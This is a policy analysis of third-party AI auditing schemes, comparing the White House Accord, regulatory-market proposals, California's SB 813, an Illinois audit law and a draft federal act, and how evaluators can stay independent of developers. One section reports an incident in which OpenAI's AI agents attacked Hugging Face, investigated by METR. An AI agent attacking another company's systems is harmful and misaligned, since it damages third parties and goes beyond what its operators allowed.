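The White House is relying on companies' promises to hire auditors, rather than on a law. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors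 may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

The table compares the Accord's terms, as announced by early December 2026, with the three other designs.

| | Clark and Hadfield, 2019 | Ball's plan | SB 813 as signed | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-set outcomes | Yes, as numbers or principles | No, private bodies write the standards | No, the state sets criteria for IVOs only | None announced; standards for internal controls to follow |
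| Licensing | Government licenses several regulators in each field | A commission licenses several private bodies | The state can approve IVOs under rules due by 2028 | None announced |
| Compulsory purchase | Yes | No, but certification limits lawsuits | No | No, companies have promised to hire auditors |
| Competition | On cost, with limits on market share and easy switching | Between private bodies, with few rules | Possible, but the law has no rules to promote it | No rules announced |
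| Power to penalise companies | Regulators can collect fines | Private bodies can withdraw certification | None for IVOs | None announced for auditors |
| Loss of licence | When a regulator's results fall short | For negligence, such as ignoring violations | For misconduct or incompetence, under procedures still to come | No licence to lose |

The last row matters most because Clark and Hadfield rely on the threat of losing a licence to prevent leniency. Ball's commission could punish a body for ignoring violations, but it would have to find the negligence first. California has started to create a threat against dishonest IVOs, but not yet against honest ones whose tests miss real dangers.

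In Illinois, by contrast, a law signed in July requires major frontier developers to buy an independent audit every year (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need. The auditors report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following a safety framework that the developer wrote itself. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit.

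Illinois has thus created demand for auditors, while California is still working out how to approve them. An IVO that California approves might find its first clients among developers that need an audit under Illinois law, if it also meets that state's requirements.

The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would combine the two approaches. A federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year. The IVO would check that the developer was obeying the act and judge whether its safety framework was adequate. The centre could suspend or revoke an IVO's licence and refer a developer to the Attorney General. The draft is much closer to the regulatory market than SB 813 is, but the government would still impose penalties, and an IVO would mostly examine a developer's procedures rather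 than being accountable for the developer's results.

Hadfield and Freedman argue that a market could grow even if developers had no duty to buy verification. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and large customers and governments could refuse to buy from unverified ones. They also cite an Ohio bill that would give verified developers a presumption of reasonable care, similar to the one California dropped. But they acknowledge that insurers can't price AI risk without clear liability rules, so this private demand would still depend partly on legislators.

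### An investigation on the developer's credits

A 2026 investigation by METR, a non-profit evaluator, shows how hard it can be for an outside auditor to cover its own costs. METR examined an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan reports that the work used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

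The gift doesn't show that METR was lenient. OpenAI's models may have been the most useful ones for the job, and a non-profit might not have been able to afford so much computing. But if an investigator needs $400,000 of help from the company under investigation, the company can limit the inquiry by offering less. A related model could also share a weakness with the model that caused the incident and overlook the same things.

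SB 813's rule against payments that depend on the result would still let a developer decide how many computing credits to give, as long as it gave them unconditionally. A regulator with many clients could use their fees to buy its own computing, which would be a practical advantage of Clark and Hadfield's design if frontier AI had more developers.

Anthropic proposed another answer in a framework it published in June 2026, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. The framework would require developers of advanced systems to work regularly with an independent evaluator. The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and an unredacted risk report, and could publish its criticisms. Government funding, or pooled money from several sources, would keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. This arrangement resembles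 the central fund in the Gujarat trial.

The committee's list of supporters and opponents of SB 813 for its July hearing does not include Anthropic, although the company publicly supported the Illinois law. Anthropic's general position goes well beyond California's scheme. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control, and for the power to block unsafe models. He modeled this on the Federal Aviation Administration, a single public agency, so his proposal overlaps with Clark's on compulsory testing, but he was not endorsing a regulatory market.

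### Would a bad audit be worse than none?

In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, supports the aim of outside assessment but warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than the public. Its concerns include audits that miss the most important sources of risk or ignore the harms that affect people most. It cites as an example a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

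A second objection is that the tests are immature, as Fathom's panellists also said. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluators can't easily predict how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A state licence would solve none of these problems, but it might make customers and courts trust the results too much.

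Supporters of SB 813 reply that waiting has drawbacks too. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that nobody has reliable standards for deciding who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that this gap becomes harder to defend as systems improve. It also argued that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. However, the alliance was defending the June version of the bill, in which a permanent commission would have kept the standards up to date.

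The history of California's other AI bills gives some support for approving auditors first and requiring audits later. Several earlier bills, including the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, contained audit requirements that legislators removed before the final vote. Business groups had complained that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and lacked standards and accountability. SB 813 and AB 1405 address part of that complaint, so opponents of a future audit requirement will find it harder to say that nobody is qualified.

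The law also addresses TechNet's worry about conflicting state rules. Where practicable, the agency must align its criteria with existing auditing standards and accept audits that a company has already obtained for similar purposes. That should save companies money, but the audits could be too narrow, as the Center for Democracy and Technology warns, if the agency accepts reviews of a company's paperwork where tests of its AI systems are needed.
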